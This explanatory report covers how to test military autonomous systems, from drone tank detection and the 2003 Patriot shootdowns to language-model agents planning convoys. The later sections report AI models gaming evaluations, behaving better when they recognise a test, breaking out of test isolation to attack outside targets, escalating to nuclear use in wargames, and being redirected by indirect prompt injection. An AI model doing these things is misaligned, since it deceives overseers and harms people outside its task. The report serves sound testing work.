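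Suppose the simulator predicts a miss in 10 per cent of all scenes. On the range, the team tests 100 scenes where the simulator predicted a miss and 100 where it predicted success. The software misses the tank in 60 of the first group and 8 of the second. The corrected miss rate is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.08, or about 13 per cent, and more than half of the real misses occur where the simulator predicted none. The 8 could well have been 4 or 15, but the team now knows that the simulator underestimates the miss rate and has eight unpredicted failures to examine. If all eight involve a low sun, for instance, the developers can improve how the simulator draws glare, and the team can search again.

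Live trials on this scale can't confirm a very low failure rate, so an importance sampling estimate of 1 in 100,000 would be precise for the simulator but only a guess for the drone. Comparing several simulators, as the white paper suggests, can reveal errors that only one of them has, but it may miss errors they share, such as those from using the same textbook formula for smoke.

Snow is harder still, because the team has no footage of it from its own drones to compare with the simulated version. If the search finds that the software misses white-painted tanks on simulated snow, the team has good reason to warn the brigade, but if it finds no failures, the team has very little evidence that the software will work on real snow.

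If a system is too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate credibly, *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) proposes treating it like a newly qualified doctor. The armed forces would field its least risky function first, under supervision, and have it record what it would have done with the riskier ones. The brigade could do something similar above the snow line. While operators watch all the footage themselves, the drone can record the boxes it would have drawn without displaying them. The team can then compare those boxes with what the operators found and with any later check of the ground, and use the differences to correct the simulated snow.

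## Live trials with operators and an opposing force

In a live trial, soldiers use the real system on real ground while other soldiers try to defeat it. If the system searches for tanks in drone video, for example, the camera shakes and its lens collects dust. The operator may be tired and also has a radio to answer. The soldiers hiding the tanks want to win, and they can try things that nobody programmed into the simulator.

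Live trials can't reproduce everything. Defense One's *The Air Force Doesn’t Know How to Test Its Future Robotic Wingmen* quotes Major General Robert McMurry, who led the Air Force Research Laboratory in 2016, as saying "you can't get the environment you need to test it in the real world". He planned to rely on simulation instead, which makes sense for autonomous fighters because no test range can supply a hostile air force. But a brigade can imitate an enemy tank company fairly well, and simulators are particularly bad at imitating tired operators.

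The drone's team has assigned all but 23 of its 2,100 scenes. It could free another 299 by giving up one of its three claims of fewer than 1 failure in 100. It would then have 322 unassigned scenes, or a little over six days of flying. Giving up the claim would be a real loss, but a claim about one fixed condition is less useful if the enemy can change that condition.

### From safety limits to free play

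The team first writes down the conditions that will stop the trial, such as a drone leaving the range or dropping below a set height. The operators' reports go to an umpire, never to a loaded gun, and the umpire works out what the artillery would have hit. Porter and colleagues describe software that the US Air Force was developing to take control from an untested program when an aircraft breaks such limits. That software may not exist early in a project, but a human safety operator can take control instead, provided the task is slow enough for a person to oversee.

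Every vehicle carries a tracker, and all the clocks are synchronized. The drone records each frame and each detection box, while the team records the operator's screen and actions. Porter and colleagues argue that observers taking notes can't replace such records. An observer might write "dusk, light smoke" for a hundred scenes that differ in ways that affect the software, and the developers could not reproduce the failure from that note. Records of each step from camera to operator also help to locate the fault, and each fault needs a different repair. If nobody reports a tank, the camera may have failed to capture it, the software may have scored it too low, the radio link may have dropped the box, or the operator may have ignored it.

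The operators also need to be competent before the trial starts. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, warns in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) that if a crew has not mastered a system, nobody can tell whether a bad result comes from the system or the crew. Organisers often script events to suit a weak crew, which keeps the trial on schedule but teaches them very little. The drone's team could avoid this by requiring operators to pass a test on recorded footage first, and by choosing ordinary soldiers over the developer's own staff.

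The trial can start with scripted runs, in which the team places the vehicles and repeats each condition several times. In the free play that follows, the opposing force gets a goal, such as moving ten tanks across a valley without the operators reporting them. It may use any means available to the real enemy, within the safety limits. The operators don't know what is coming. On the first day, the opposing force knows only that a drone is overhead. On the second, it sees the footage from the first, and on the third, it gets the team's list of conditions in which the algorithm performs poorly. This sequence imitates an enemy who first watches the drone, then captures one.

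Free play does not produce a failure rate, because the opposing force keeps repeating whatever works. When it finds a trick, the team should restage the trick in perhaps 20 scripted runs to see how reliably it works and which part of it matters.

Opposing forces rarely have the enemy's equipment. Porter and colleagues point out that a human pilot can pretend an American F-35 is a Chinese jet, but a neural network can't. If an autonomous fighter ignores the F-35, the testers don't know whether it failed to see an enemy or correctly recognised a friend. They suggest building systems in separate stages, so that testers can relabel the F-35 as a Chinese jet after one stage recognises it and before the next decides how to respond. The drone's software marks armoured vehicles from any army, so there is less need for relabelling when testing it. But finding the brigade's own tanks is weak evidence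 that it will find tanks with a different outline.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in much more crowded airspace, and the Army at first told its crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews then used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army came out of the war with great confidence in it.

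During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March when the Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the computer's criteria covered many such missiles from around the world, and were so broad that the Tornado's descent met them. The battery sent an encrypted radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply. The British inquiry concluded that the aircraft's equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. The battery had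 not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted query. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The operators saw the symbol for a missile coming straight at them and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

The inquiry says the crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. Hawley puts the time at less than ten seconds. The difference affects how much anyone could have expected of the operators, who could have called the neighbouring battery in a minute but could hardly have read the screen in ten seconds. Either way, their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms.

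After the Tornado shootdown, units left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, apparently so that commanders could take a second look before anything fired. Hawley describes how this failed when the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, a false track that investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. As the interceptor neared the place where the ballistic missile should have been, its seeker detected the F/A-18.

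Hawley's 2007 report said that Patriot had misclassified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. Testing for that error means flying aircraft past the radar, whereas testing the other account, in which interference produced a false track, means creating interference and watching what the headquarters does about the track. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that a military investigation pointed to operators at two Patriot batteries. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director, which Hawley thought unjustified because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

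The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, judged Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Patriot shot down two of these aircraft, or about 1 per 20,000 sorties, and testers would need some 60,000 trials without a failure to show a lower rate. A trial that counted only how many friendly aircraft flew past safely would have made Patriot look excellent, even though 2 of the 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft.

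The board found that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and that air defence units did not share a common picture of the sky. It also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation, with operators trained to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board wanted operators to have more control and, in an extract that Hawley quotes, training that included "unbriefed surprises".

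Hawley's team studied the shootdowns at the request of Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre. Patriot's classification errors had already appeared in a series of operational tests. The developers did not fully fix them, and crews were not warned about them in training. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the errors, but no one tested whether they could. The drone's team makes the same assumption whenever it says the operator will catch a wrong box.

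A 2006 trial of a software upgrade meant to correct many of these problems again produced too many engagements of friendly aircraft. Hawley's colleagues came under heavy pressure to approve the upgrade and leave the repairs until later. The Army had a formal procedure for holding programme managers accountable for faults in equipment but none for holding the training commands accountable for faults in training, so no one was required to act on the findings about training. In 2017 Hawley wrote that similar errors still occurred in Patriot tests, especially when events departed from the script.

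Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he has some reason to see the shootdowns as proof that he was right. But the Defense Science Board and the British inquiry also criticised the training. So did an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), which said that after 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles, operators had lost some of the skills needed to track everything in the air. *Machine Failing* (2024), which examines the shootdowns as one of four cases, argues that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software also contribute to military accidents.

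The board expected more operator control to help, but Hawley doubts that people can reliably supervise a complex automatic system at all, because they can't stay alert for hours while nothing happens. He also accepts that a large missile attack would overwhelm people who tried to approve every shot. The Army has since taught crews to question the system's classifications, though Hawley thinks their training is still too short. Nobody can say in general whether an operator is an effective safeguard, but a trial can test this for one system and one kind of crew.

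### Measuring automation bias

According to Hawley, operators with automation bias stop looking for things the machine has not flagged and accept its recommendations without checking. With the drone, an operator might overlook a tank that has no box around it, or report a tractor that has one.

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for evaluation software that could compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. Defense News correspondent Michael Peck reported that the unit also wanted to measure operators' workload and see how the teams coped when networks degraded.

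The drone's team could make this comparison with footage it already has, which costs no flying time. It picks 100 recorded scenes with one tank each and 100 with none. An operator who sees a scene twice will remember it, so the team works with pairs of operators. One watches half the scenes with boxes and the other half without, and their partner does the reverse. Each pair therefore gives one viewing of every scene with boxes and one without. For the software alone, the team just counts the boxes. The results might look like this:

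| | Tanks reported, out of 100 | False reports in 100 scenes without a tank |
|---|---|---|
| Operators alone | 80 | 6 |
| Software alone | 85 | 15 |
| Operators with software | 88 | 11 |

Operators and software together find more tanks than either does alone, so the software seems to help. The team should then look at the 15 tanks that the software missed. Suppose operators without boxes reported 12 of those, and operators with boxes reported only 4. That would mean the boxes had nearly stopped operators from searching for themselves. If they had searched as carefully as before and also reported every tank with a box, they would have found 97.

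The team can therefore measure automation bias as the operators' accuracy without the software minus their accuracy with it, counting only the scenes that the software got wrong. In this example, the difference is 12 in 15 minus 4 in 15, or 53 percentage points. The same subtraction works for false alarms. If operators alone wrongly reported a tank in 2 of the 15 scenes with a false box, and operators with the software did so in 9, the false boxes misled them in 7 more scenes. The scenes that the software got right show whether operators reject good advice. These operators seldom did, since they reported 84 of the 85 tanks that the software had boxed.

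Fifteen scenes and two operators are too few for firm conclusions, so the team should repeat the comparison with more pairs. It should also vary the workload, since an operator who checks the whole picture with one drone may stop doing so with four.

Short sessions probably make people look more alert than they will be on operations. Vane described his operators' problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". To measure alertness late in a shift, the team could give operators a full six-hour shift of recorded footage and remove the box from one tank near the end. Planting many errors would be quicker, but it would teach the operators to be suspicious. With one error per shift, each shift gives a single result. If operators noticed the missing box in 15 of 30 shifts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 31 to 69 per cent. Even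 this imprecise estimate would be enough to stop a commander from assuming that operators catch nearly everything.

### An enemy who learns

Paul Scharre, an analyst of military technology, describes a much cheaper kind of trial in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. In a DARPA project, Marines spent six days walking around while engineers trained software to detect people. On the seventh day, the engineers put the system in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted most of the way, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a small fir tree.

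The story comes from a DARPA official's recollection, and eight people on one day are a small sample. It is still strong evidence of a gap, because a human sentry would have noticed every one of them. The software had learned from footage of people who had no reason to hide, so more footage of that kind would not have helped.

An enemy who stops using tactics the drone detects and repeats those it misses keeps changing the operational profile, the mix of conditions the drone faces in use. Testers therefore have no fixed probability distribution to sample from. More trials under last month's mix would make their estimate of the drone's performance more precise, but only for conditions the enemy has since changed.

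Suppose that in a free-play trial the operators report 45 of 50 tanks on the first day, 37 on the second and 21 on the third, as the opposing force learns to avoid detection. The average is 69 per cent, but the daily rate fell from 90 per cent to 42. The daily figures would be more useful to the brigade, along with the measures that caused the fall and an estimate of how hard each would be for a real enemy to use. A tank crew can put up a camouflage net in minutes, but somersaulting to avoid detection is impractical across a mountain range.

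Porter and colleagues also suggest measuring how quickly an adversary finds a new weakness and how quickly the developers can remove it. Suppose the opposing force needs two days to find a weakness after each repair, and the developers need ten days to fix it. The enemy would then be able to exploit a weakness on ten days out of every twelve. Cutting the repair time to two days would reduce that to half the time. For some systems, a faster repair may be worth more than a slightly better detector, as long as the team has time to test the repair.

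DARPA has since started a programme called SABER, short for Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness. It aims to build a red team, a group of testers who play the attacker, for AI on ground vehicles and aircraft. Most published attacks on recognition software come from laboratories, and it is unclear how many would still work with mud, distance and a moving camera. DARPA's announcement of SABER gave no results, so a commander can't use it to judge any particular system. For now, the drone's team would do well to borrow a platoon of soldiers and offer them a prize for fooling the software.

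### Trials of aircraft and boats

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that software can fly, with safety pilots on board who can take over. DARPA reported in April 2024 that AI programs first flew it in December 2022 and fought practice dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human in September 2023. The team made 21 test flights in that time and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The safety pilots did not have to take over during the dogfights.

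DARPA's statement seems to conflict with Josh Wallin's account in Air & Space Forces Magazine, in which the pilots kept switching the autonomy off. Both are probably true, because Wallin describes the software's first flights outside the simulator, while DARPA's statement covers only the dogfights at the end. The programme team evidently learned a lot in between.

The 21 flights did not produce a reliability figure. The team changed an average of nearly 5,000 lines of code per flight, so most flights tested a different version of the program. Even if all 21 had tested the same version and no pilot had ever taken over, the team could only have claimed, at 95 per cent confidence, that pilots would take over on fewer than about 13 per cent of flights. A short series of flights with constant repairs is useful for developing a system but gives little evidence that it is finished.

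Safety pilots also affect the result, because when one takes over, the team never sees what the software would have done next. The team should record the pilot's reason each time and then replay the situation in a simulator. A takeover that prevented a collision reveals a software fault, but if the pilot simply disliked an unfamiliar but safe manoeuvre, the problem is trust, which training may fix.

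The US Navy's trials of drone boats went worse. Reuters reported in August 2025 that one boat stalled during a test off California the previous month. While officials tried to fix the software, a boat from a different company hit it, went over its deck and landed back in the water. Some weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. A person with direct knowledge of both incidents blamed human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software from outside suppliers.

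It is better to find such faults in a trial off California than in a war, but the support boat's captain was in danger, which suggests that the safety limits were inadequate. The collision also involved two boats, and a test of either one alone might have shown only a harmless stall. Porter and colleagues had warned in 2020 that autonomous systems can change one another's behaviour in ways that separate tests don't reveal, and had recommended regular joint exercises to look for such changes. The drone's team should likewise fly all four drones together and cut the link to one of them, to see where it goes and whether the operator notices.

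### Graded fielding

A system can pass its trials and still not be ready for every task. Porter and colleagues apply their model of the newly qualified doctor to an autonomous fighter. An air force would first approve the aircraft only for reconnaissance, while the aircraft records when it would have used electronic attack. If those decisions are good, the air force would allow electronic attack with a human approving each use, and later relax that requirement too. The riskier functions are already built into the aircraft but stay locked. If the software changes between stages, the air force must repeat some of the earlier tests.

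For the drone, the stages could follow the different ways in which operators rely on the boxes:

| Stage | What operators do | What the team checks before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch all the footage, with the boxes hidden | Whether the hidden boxes match what is on the ground |
| 2 | Watch all the footage from one drone, with boxes | Whether they still find tanks that have no box |
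| 3 | Watch two drones, with boxes | Whether they miss more than with one |
| 4 | Watch four drones and skip footage without boxes | Whether reviewers find tanks in the skipped footage |

In the first stage the team has no trackers on the enemy's tanks, so it has to compare two imperfect searches. Suppose the operators find 60 tanks and the software's hidden boxes mark 54, with 50 in both groups, for a total of 64 different tanks. The software found 50 of the operators' 60, or five in six. If the two searches are independent, its 54 should be about five-sixths of all the tanks there, which means about 65 tanks in total and only one that both missed. But the true number is probably higher, because a good camouflage net hides a tank from the operator and the software alike. Only a later visit to the ground or another sensor can show how much higher.

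The team also can't learn how people will react to the boxes while they are hidden, because operators can't come to depend on boxes they don't see and the enemy can't learn from artillery fire that the boxes never caused. Automation bias and enemy adaptation may both first appear in stage 2, so the team should expect results to get worse for a while and should not promise the brigade a date for stage 4.

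In stage 4 nobody watches the footage without boxes, so any tanks in it go unnoticed and the records will show very few misses, however many there are. The brigade would need to have reviewers search a random sample of the skipped footage, perhaps one hour in every 20. If they find more tanks than the brigade agreed to accept, the operators go back to stage 3.

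## Testing language models and agents that advise commanders

The drone's recognition software turns each frame into a set of boxes, and testers can check a box against a tracker on a real vehicle. An agent that advises commanders is harder to check. Suppose the brigade's headquarters also gets an agent that plans the next day's supply convoys. Each evening, in about 20 steps, it looks up where the drone last detected enemy vehicles, checks the weather and the bridges, collects supply requests from units, and proposes routes for an officer to approve.

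### What changes with an agent

An agent can reach a good answer through faulty steps. The convoy agent might misread the date on an old report and pick a safe road only because of that mistake. A tester who marked only the final route would pass the agent, even though the same mistake could send a later convoy into an ambush. The team therefore has to record every step the agent takes and mark those steps as well as the route.

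The agent also picks its own inputs. If the team compares plans for fog with plans for clear weather, the agent may check the forecast repeatedly in fog and never open the latest drone reports. If the fog plans turn out worse, the team can't tell whether the fog or the missing reports made them worse. Richard and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to record every response the agent gets from outside so that testers can replay a run with identical inputs. A replay helps testers find the fault, but it can't show which sources the agent would choose next time.

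An agent's memory can change how it behaves from one run to the next. In one of their scenarios, an agent updates a naval force's picture of the sea from watch to watch. It passes on its inferences along with the sensors' observations without marking which is which. The convoy agent might likewise note on Monday that a bridge is probably open, then treat the note as a fact on Thursday. The team can measure the effect by running the same task with several sets of old notes and once with none.

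Finally, a language model receives its instructions and its documents in the same form, as text, so it may follow a command that someone has hidden in a document the agent retrieves. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. An enemy could use it to steer convoys towards a particular road. Checking an input's format doesn't help much, because a malicious sentence can be well formed. The team could plant harmless instructions, such as to end the plan with a certain word, in each type of document the agent reads and count how often the agent follows them.

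### Reliability over 20 steps

Suppose a plan is sound only if every step is right, and the agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A 20-step plan then has a 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 82 per cent, chance of being sound, and a 100-step plan has about a 37 per cent chance. For 99 per cent of 20-step plans to be sound, the agent could fail at only about one step in 2,000. Showing that failure rate with 95 per cent confidence takes about 6,000 steps without a failure. Testing 299 complete plans involves about as many steps, so testing the steps separately doesn't reduce the testing needed.

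Steps are seldom independent, because each one uses what the earlier ones produced. A confusing set of reports may spoil ten steps of one plan and none of the next. If 99 per cent of all the steps in real plans are correct, the share of sound plans could be anywhere from 80 per cent, if every error falls in a different plan, to 99 per cent, if the errors all fall in the same few plans.

The 99 per cent figure may be too high. If the team measured it by giving the agent correct inputs at every step, it doesn't apply to step 15 of a real plan, which has to work from the results of the first 14. A later step can also correct an earlier mistake, which makes the outcome better than calculated. The team should measure the agent's reliability on complete plans and use tests of single steps to find what to repair.

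### Eight assumptions behind existing tests

Richard and colleagues collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and worked out what each practice assumes about the system. They found eight assumptions and argue that all of them hold less well for agents. The examples in the second column apply the assumptions to the convoy agent.

| What testers assume | How the convoy agent could break the assumption |
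|---|---|
| They can sort behaviour into classes and test a few cases from each | It combines units, roads and times in ways that nobody listed |
| They know the inputs in advance | It decides which reports to open |
| The connected tools and databases stay the same | A new unit joins the brigade and the agent starts reading its records |
| Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | A different first step leads to a different plan |
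| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Its notes alter its behaviour while the software stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | It begins to favour speed over safety after units complain of delays |
| Tests of the parts predict the behaviour of the whole | One helper agent plans fuel for dawn, and another plans escorts for noon |
| A person can supervise the system | It revises routes faster than an officer can check them |

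To illustrate the first assumption, they describe an agent that proposes two troop movements. One sends a maintenance unit from one support area to another. The other, an hour before an attack, removes the unit that screens the main attacking force, leaving that force exposed when it is most vulnerable. A tester who sorts proposals by type would class both as unit reassignments and test only one, so the agent would pass if that one were the maintenance move.

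Sorting units by the consequences of moving them would help. The team could put every unit with a task in the next 12 hours into a separate class and require an officer's approval before the agent moves one. But somebody has to think of each distinction. For example, this rule would not protect a unit that has no task but owns the brigade's only bridge-laying vehicle.

Richard and colleagues admit that they ran no empirical tests. They inferred the problems from descriptions of agents and test methods, and most of the literature they used predates the military agents it would apply to. Classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems, and public documents leave out much of what experienced testers do. Richard and colleagues give good reasons to expect existing tests to mislead, but they don't measure how often this happens.

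### Claims that testing can still support

Richard and colleagues think the public evidence can't support a broad claim, such as that the agent plans convoys safely. They list ten narrower claims that testers might be able to support if the methods mature. The first is that the agent is fit for one bounded role. For the convoy agent, that might mean proposing routes for up to 30 lorries, inside the brigade's own area, using only a fixed list of sources.

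Another claim is that graders can recognise an unsafe plan from its recorded steps, even when the final route looks acceptable. There is no simple way to check whether a plan is correct, and reading 20 steps of every plan takes people a long time. Testers can ask a second language model to judge the plans, but its marks need checking too. In the first benchmark to compare such judges with expert marks, none did well on every type of task. The benchmark paper cites another study in which researchers changed an agent's written reasoning but none of its actions, and the judges' false-positive rate rose by up to 90 per cent. The convoy team should have a judge mark the agent's actions rather than its explanations, and have officers mark a sample of the same plans.

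A third claim is that a separate program checks the most serious actions against written rules before the agent can carry them out. The team would also have to know how much the agent's plans vary when it repeats a task from the same starting memory. Otherwise the team couldn't tell whether a different plan later on meant that the agent had changed or was only normal variation.

Agents that work together also need to be tested together. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output less than 3 per cent of the time from each of two models used separately, but 43 per cent of the time by combining them. A headquarters would not combine its agents in that way, but the experiment shows that passing separate tests is weak evidence that two models are safe together.

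### Models in simulated crises

Much of the experimental evidence on language models as advisers comes from simulated crises. For *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran wargames in which models acted for invented nations. According to a summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, in sudden jumps with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases an arms race ended in nuclear use.

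Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, let five models answer in their own words and compared each model's answers to the same question. All five models' answers varied far more than differences in wording could explain. They also note that a question about one incident has fewer reasonable answers than a question about a whole crisis. A planning tool may therefore answer more consistently in a test made up of narrow questions than it will in a headquarters.

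Newer models have not removed either problem. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both sides wrote an assessment and a forecast, then simultaneously chose from 30 actions ranging from surrender to full nuclear war. They could announce one action and take another. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the other side.

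The game's rules explain part of this. The side that acted more forcefully in a turn gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Deaths had no effect on who won, so a model that escalated was often playing well. An officer who wants to know whether a tool would advise restraint needs to test it in a game that a restrained player can win.

The more useful result for testers is that GPT-5.2 behaved differently under deadlines. Against the other two models, it lost all four games that had no deadline and won six of the eight that had one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. A safety test without deadlines would have made it look far more restrained. Payne concedes that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. The number of games is also small. If GPT-5.2's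 six wins had fallen at random among its 12 games against the other models, it would still have lost all four games without a deadline about 3 per cent of the time.

Payne's game also had an accident rule, which occasionally replaced a side's action with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times because of this rule. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Several footnotes in the paper nevertheless list full nuclear war as the model's own choice. A test log should record the model's choice separately from the action the simulator carried out.

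Jensen and colleagues, who work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and at Scale AI, gave up the realism of a long game for a much larger sample. Two international relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, which the researchers turned into 9,514 prompts by varying which country made the decision and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, each model had to choose between not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force.

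The five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. On 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time, but the models chose each position about equally often, so the shuffling probably explains little of the disagreement. The most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, also chose nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9 per cent of its answers.

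The language of a prompt can change a model's advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear power on the last move of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. Each model answered 30 times for each combination of four languages and three situations. In the situation where the nuclear power was already certain to win, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Five other models recommended it in most runs whatever the language. When the English prompt also told Claude Sonnet to reason in English, its rate rose from 40 to 93 per cent. A tester could easily add such an instruction for tidiness, without expecting it to affect the result.

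### From a game to a headquarters

A game can show that a model sometimes gives a dangerous answer, if testers run it enough times. If a model gives such an answer in a fifth of its runs, testers need 14 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Games can also show whether a detail that should not matter, such as the language used, changes the advice, and whether a new version does worse than the old one on the same prompts.

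These tests can't show how often a staff would receive such advice, or act on it. Jensen and colleagues say their single multiple-choice questions do not approximate real use, and that a system with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the bare model. Their fixed options also left out answers the models would have given. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of questions on arms control, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions. They also had no human answers for comparison. In a US–China wargame they cite, models could be more aggressive than national-security experts, but the game had no nuclear options.

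Staff officers may reject a reckless plan from an advisory tool at once, or they may accept it because of automation bias. A less obvious risk comes from variation between runs, because an officer who already favours a plan can keep asking until the tool recommends it. If it does so in one run in five, he has a 67 per cent chance of getting that recommendation within five tries. The commander would see only the last answer unless the system logged them all.

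To study this, the brigade could compare staffs with and without the convoy agent, just as with drone operators with and without boxes. It could slip one seriously flawed plan in among the agent's proposals. A staff exercise takes days and yields only a few decisions, so it can't replace thousands of automated runs. The team could use those runs to find the agent's worst recommendations and then show them to the staffs.

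### Models that recognise a test

A test gives misleading results if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently. Invented countries, lettered options and unusually tidy documents can all reveal that a scenario is a test. If an agent breaks a rule in 10 per cent of ordinary runs, but recognises nine tests in ten and never breaks the rule in those, testers would measure a rate of 1 per cent. Running more of the same tests would make them more confident in the wrong figure.

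How a question is framed affects the answer. Touchent presented the nuclear decision as a move in an academic board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The results therefore describe what models recommend in a game, and the same models might refuse the real request. The opposite error is just as possible if a model behaves well in an obvious safety test and worse in routine work. The convoy team could build its tests from real messages, run the same task with and without signs that it is an exercise, and compare the results. If the agent breaks more rules without those signs, the team should disregard the better result from the run that included them.

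### How to count cheating

An agent can also get a good score without doing the task. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In a June 2026 post, METR reported that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it counted runs in which the model had cheated, and that it did not regard its figures as robust.

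Suppose the convoy agent produces sound routes in 60 of 100 exercises, fails in 25, and in the other 15 edits the exercise's list of blocked roads so that a bad route passes. Its score is 75 per cent if the cheating counts as success, 60 per cent if it counts as failure, and 71 per cent if those runs are left out. A commander who wants to know how often the routes are sound needs the 60 per cent figure. Testers should report the 15 altered lists as a separate and more serious finding, because an agent with the same access in the field could alter the brigade's real records.

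The team has to set this rule before the test and keep the evidence needed to apply it. If the team stores only the final scores, nobody can later separate the sound routes from the altered lists.

### Containing the test

Testers can't rely on the wording of a task to keep an agent within it. In September 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task in about 29 per cent of runs, without being asked to. The runs took place in a full simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 6 per cent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The released version of Astra has safeguards that the tested version lacked, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use.

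In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. In the same month, OpenAI agents in an evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. It judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. Richard and colleagues treat the two companies' disclosures as signs that testers of such systems still mostly improvise and lack engineering standards.

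A military test could do harm in the same way. If someone leaves the convoy agent connected to the brigade's real message system, an exercise order might send real lorries down a mined road. The team should run the agent on copies of the records, with passwords that work nowhere else and no route to an outside network. Before each series of runs, someone who didn't build the set-up should try to break out of it. A monitor that the agent can't alter should record its actions and stop the run if it tries to access anything outside the copies.

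Such a closed test can't show which live sources the agent would consult, or how it would handle a report that arrives halfway through a plan. After the closed runs, the team could give the agent read-only access to one live source at a time and compare its routes with the staff's own. The agent would still be reading text that an enemy may have written. It should therefore have no means of sending an order until the team has tested it against instructions planted in every source it reads.

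## What safety-critical engineering requires instead of exhaustive testing

Airliners, reactors and cars contain systems that nobody has tested in every state, and regulators still approve them. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes one way to meet the main American safety rule for airliner systems. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may suit a simple system with few functions, but considers it impossible for a complex system if nobody can work out all the system's states, or impractical if there are too many to test. Manufacturers then have to analyse how the system could fail and show that they developed it carefully.

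### Aviation's one-in-a-billion target

The more harm a failure could cause, the less likely it must be. The probabilities below are averages per flight hour, given as orders of magnitude.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
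| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

With rare exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe either, even if it meets the target.

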